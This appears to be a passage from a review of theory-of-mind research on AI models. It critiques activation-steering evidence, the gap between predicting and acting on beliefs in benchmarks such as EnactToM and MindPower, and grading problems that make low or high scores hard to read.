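| Steered in the opposite direction | 50.6% | 20.6% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87.0% | 43.6% | 37.1% |
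| The same model, steered | 91.5% | 59.8% | 57.3% |

The random and opposite-direction controls show that the gains depend on the direction of the push and don't come from just any disturbance to the model.

### Why steering doesn't settle the question

The experiments in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* support the claim that the model contains information related to perspectives and that intervening on that information changes its answers. A conference summary of the paper goes further than this evidence when it states that the model is "genuinely separating perspectives, not just guessing".

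In the first-order GridToM stories, whether the door is closed determines what yellow believes, so a head that encodes only "door closed" would distinguish true beliefs from false ones perfectly. The comparison between viewpoints has a similar problem. The researchers mask everything behind a closed door in yellow's view, so a probe could detect the masked area without representing what yellow knows. Steering on either signal could still improve the answers, because each signal correlates with the right answer throughout the test.

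VisionToM's second correction is even less specific, because it comes from the difference between right and wrong answers. Those answers may also differ in how plausible they sound or how well they match the objects in the video. A model that paid more attention to the objects might do better on belief questions without reasoning any better about beliefs.

A better experiment would separate the belief from its usual cause. The door could stay closed while somebody tells yellow about the move, or stay open while yellow faces a wall. The case for a representation of beliefs would be much stronger if the same activity tracked yellow's belief in all these cases, and if steering it changed predictions about what yellow would say and do as well as where it would look.

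A gain that carries over to another test is some evidence that the score reflects theory of mind. Corrections calculated on EgoToM raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on MMToM-QA's belief questions from 47.0% to 64.3% with video alone. But always picking "there is" would score 66.7%, so the gain could also come from a change in which wording the model tends to pick.

Probes show that information is present in a model, but the model may not use it when researchers aren't steering its activations. GPT-4o could accurately represent who saw what and still answer from learned patterns instead. Outside researchers can't check this because they don't have access to its attention heads.

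### Predicting a belief and acting on it

A model that predicts beliefs correctly may not use its predictions. *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others think or do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to what they think or do. Suppose a model plays rock, paper, scissors against someone who always plays rock. If it predicts rock every time but keeps playing scissors, it has literal theory of mind but not functional theory of mind.

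Riemer and colleagues had language models play simple games with very simple partners. They found that models could be good at prediction and poor at adapting, or the reverse. They argue that benchmarks are "broken" because these tests measure prediction, while people who deal with a model usually care how it behaves towards them. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the same problem the knowing-doing gap.

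*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures both abilities on the same tasks. Several copies of a model control characters in a simulated household. Each character has private information, can enter only some rooms and can send only a few messages. One may know which cabinet an object belongs in, while only another can reach it. A run succeeds if everything ends up in the right place. Afterwards, the characters answer questions about what the others know. To exclude tasks that are too hard for other reasons, the researchers kept only those that models could complete when every character had all the information.

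The headline result is that none of the seven models completed any task in the hard set three times out of three, although they answered 45.0% of the belief questions correctly. Those figures use different measures, because the second is an average over single runs. On that measure, the models completed 5.2% of the hard tasks, which is still a large gap. The standard set looks quite different:

| Average over single runs | Standard: task completed | Standard: questions right | Hard: task completed | Hard: questions right |
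|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Average of all seven models | 18.7% | 19.1% | 5.2% | 45.0% |

On the standard set, there is no overall gap between acting and answering, and both Gemini models do better at acting. The researchers generated the hard set from examples that models had mostly failed to complete, which partly explains its low completion rates. All seven models also did better on the hard set's belief questions than on the standard set's. The percentages fit 40 tasks per set, not the full 150, so a model that completed none of the hard tasks three times in a row could still have a true rate of several percent.

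In one failure, a character knew which cabinet was the target but told its partners only after they had put the object in the wrong one and used up their messages. Juneja and colleagues attribute 37 of 40 sampled failures to mistakes in tracking or sharing knowledge. Some of these could equally be planning mistakes, since a character can know that its partner needs a fact and still send it too late.

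*MindPower* tests whether models can plan helpful actions from video. In its 590 simulated home scenes, a model may see Alice leave an object, someone else move it, and Alice return to search for it. The model has to notice that Alice is mistaken, decide how to help and write a plan in commands such as "open (fridge)". Nine trained people did better than the models. GPT-4o scored 2.91% for actions when it first described the scene and everyone's beliefs, desires and intentions, and 0.82% when it went straight to a decision. Almost all its plans failed even with the extra steps, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure comes from misunderstanding Alice and how much from having to write the plan in a fixed vocabulary.

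Models can sometimes act on beliefs as well as they answer questions about them. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, reversed the Sally-Anne test by asking models to create a belief. To make Sally think the marble is in the basket when it is in the box, a model could let her see it in the basket, send her out and then move it. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of 600 such tasks and was the only one of six models to beat people, though people used a visual interface and the models worked in text. On false beliefs, GPT-5 did about as well at acting as at answering questions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success were about an eighth as high when it had to act, which would lower a 90% success rate to a little over 50%.

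*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tests models with a word game in which success depends on what a partner doesn't know. Two copies of a model, each with a profession, must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose one is a baker and the other a sailor, and only the baker knows both professions. The baker should choose "anchor" over "bread", because the sailor has no reason to think of bread. Gemini 3.1 Pro managed this almost every time, while most of the 14 models did so in only 20% to 30% of games. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini struggled unless prompted to consider what its partner knew. Gemini also wrote the scenarios, which may have given it some advantage.

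### The case for measuring prediction

The objection that benchmarks only measure prediction is strongest for systems that work alongside people, such as household robots. It is weaker for a model that describes a film to a blind viewer or warns a caregiver that a patient seems confused, because such a model needs to understand people correctly but someone else decides how to respond.

Prediction questions also help identify the cause of a mistake. If a robot brings the wrong cup, it may have misread what its owner wanted, forgotten where the cup was or dropped the right one on the way. A question about the owner's goal separates the first possibility from the others. Without such a question, a test of action measures theory of mind together with planning, memory and the ability to follow a simulator's rules.

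Successful action doesn't prove that a model understands its partner either. A character that always broadcasts everything it knows may complete many cooperative tasks without considering who needs which fact. Limiting messages makes this harder, but a model could still learn a habit that suits the test. Action tests therefore also need the altered questions that expose regularities in prediction tests.

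### The same standards for low scores

A model may fail a test because it lacks theory of mind, but it may also have seen too little, misunderstood the format or given a reasonable answer that the graders didn't expect. In GridToM, GPT-4o correctly answered only 75.9% of the basic questions about the number and colours of the triangles and which rooms they entered, compared with 99.9% for people. Some of its errors about beliefs may therefore have come from errors about the scene. DeepSeek-VL2-small scored 5.9% on the same questions, but 89.9% of its replies were invalid, so its score barely measures what it saw.

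An ambiguous story can also make a sensible answer look like a failure. De Haan and colleagues used a story in which a boy cleaning the kitchen cabinets drops a bag of flour, which bursts. His father comes in and says, "Wow, everything is so clean now!" The expected answer is that the father is being sarcastic. Two models raised this possibility but answered that he hadn't yet noticed the flour, and they lost marks. A picture of the father staring at the floor would make the sarcasm much clearer.

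People's scores can reveal such problems. *CoMMET* consists of illustrated children's stories with free-answer questions, and a story counts as correct only if every answer is right. In one type of story, a boy called Leo asks his mother for a toy car and then changes his mind, but the shop is too noisy for her to hear. The car is sold out, so she buys him a robot, which happens to be what he now wants. She tells him that the shop didn't have the toy he asked for. Test-takers must explain why Leo is surprised when he opens the bag.

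The reference answer has several steps. Leo didn't realise that his mother hadn't heard him, so he thought the robot was sold out. People got only 25% of the stories in this category right, with or without the pictures. Adults can surely follow a story written for children, so the more likely causes are short answers, strict grading or unclear questions. A model could score 25% for the same reasons, so that score wouldn't by itself show that the model can't understand beliefs about beliefs.

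The same caution applies to *CoMMET*'s best result. On illustrated stories whose text contains all the necessary information, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 92.48% and people scored 80.99%. The model may have given more complete answers, which helps a lot when the scoring rule requires every answer to be right. The test also gives feedback between questions. In Leo's story, it follows a wrong first answer with a reminder that his mother didn't hear him, which supplies the false belief that the later questions depend on.
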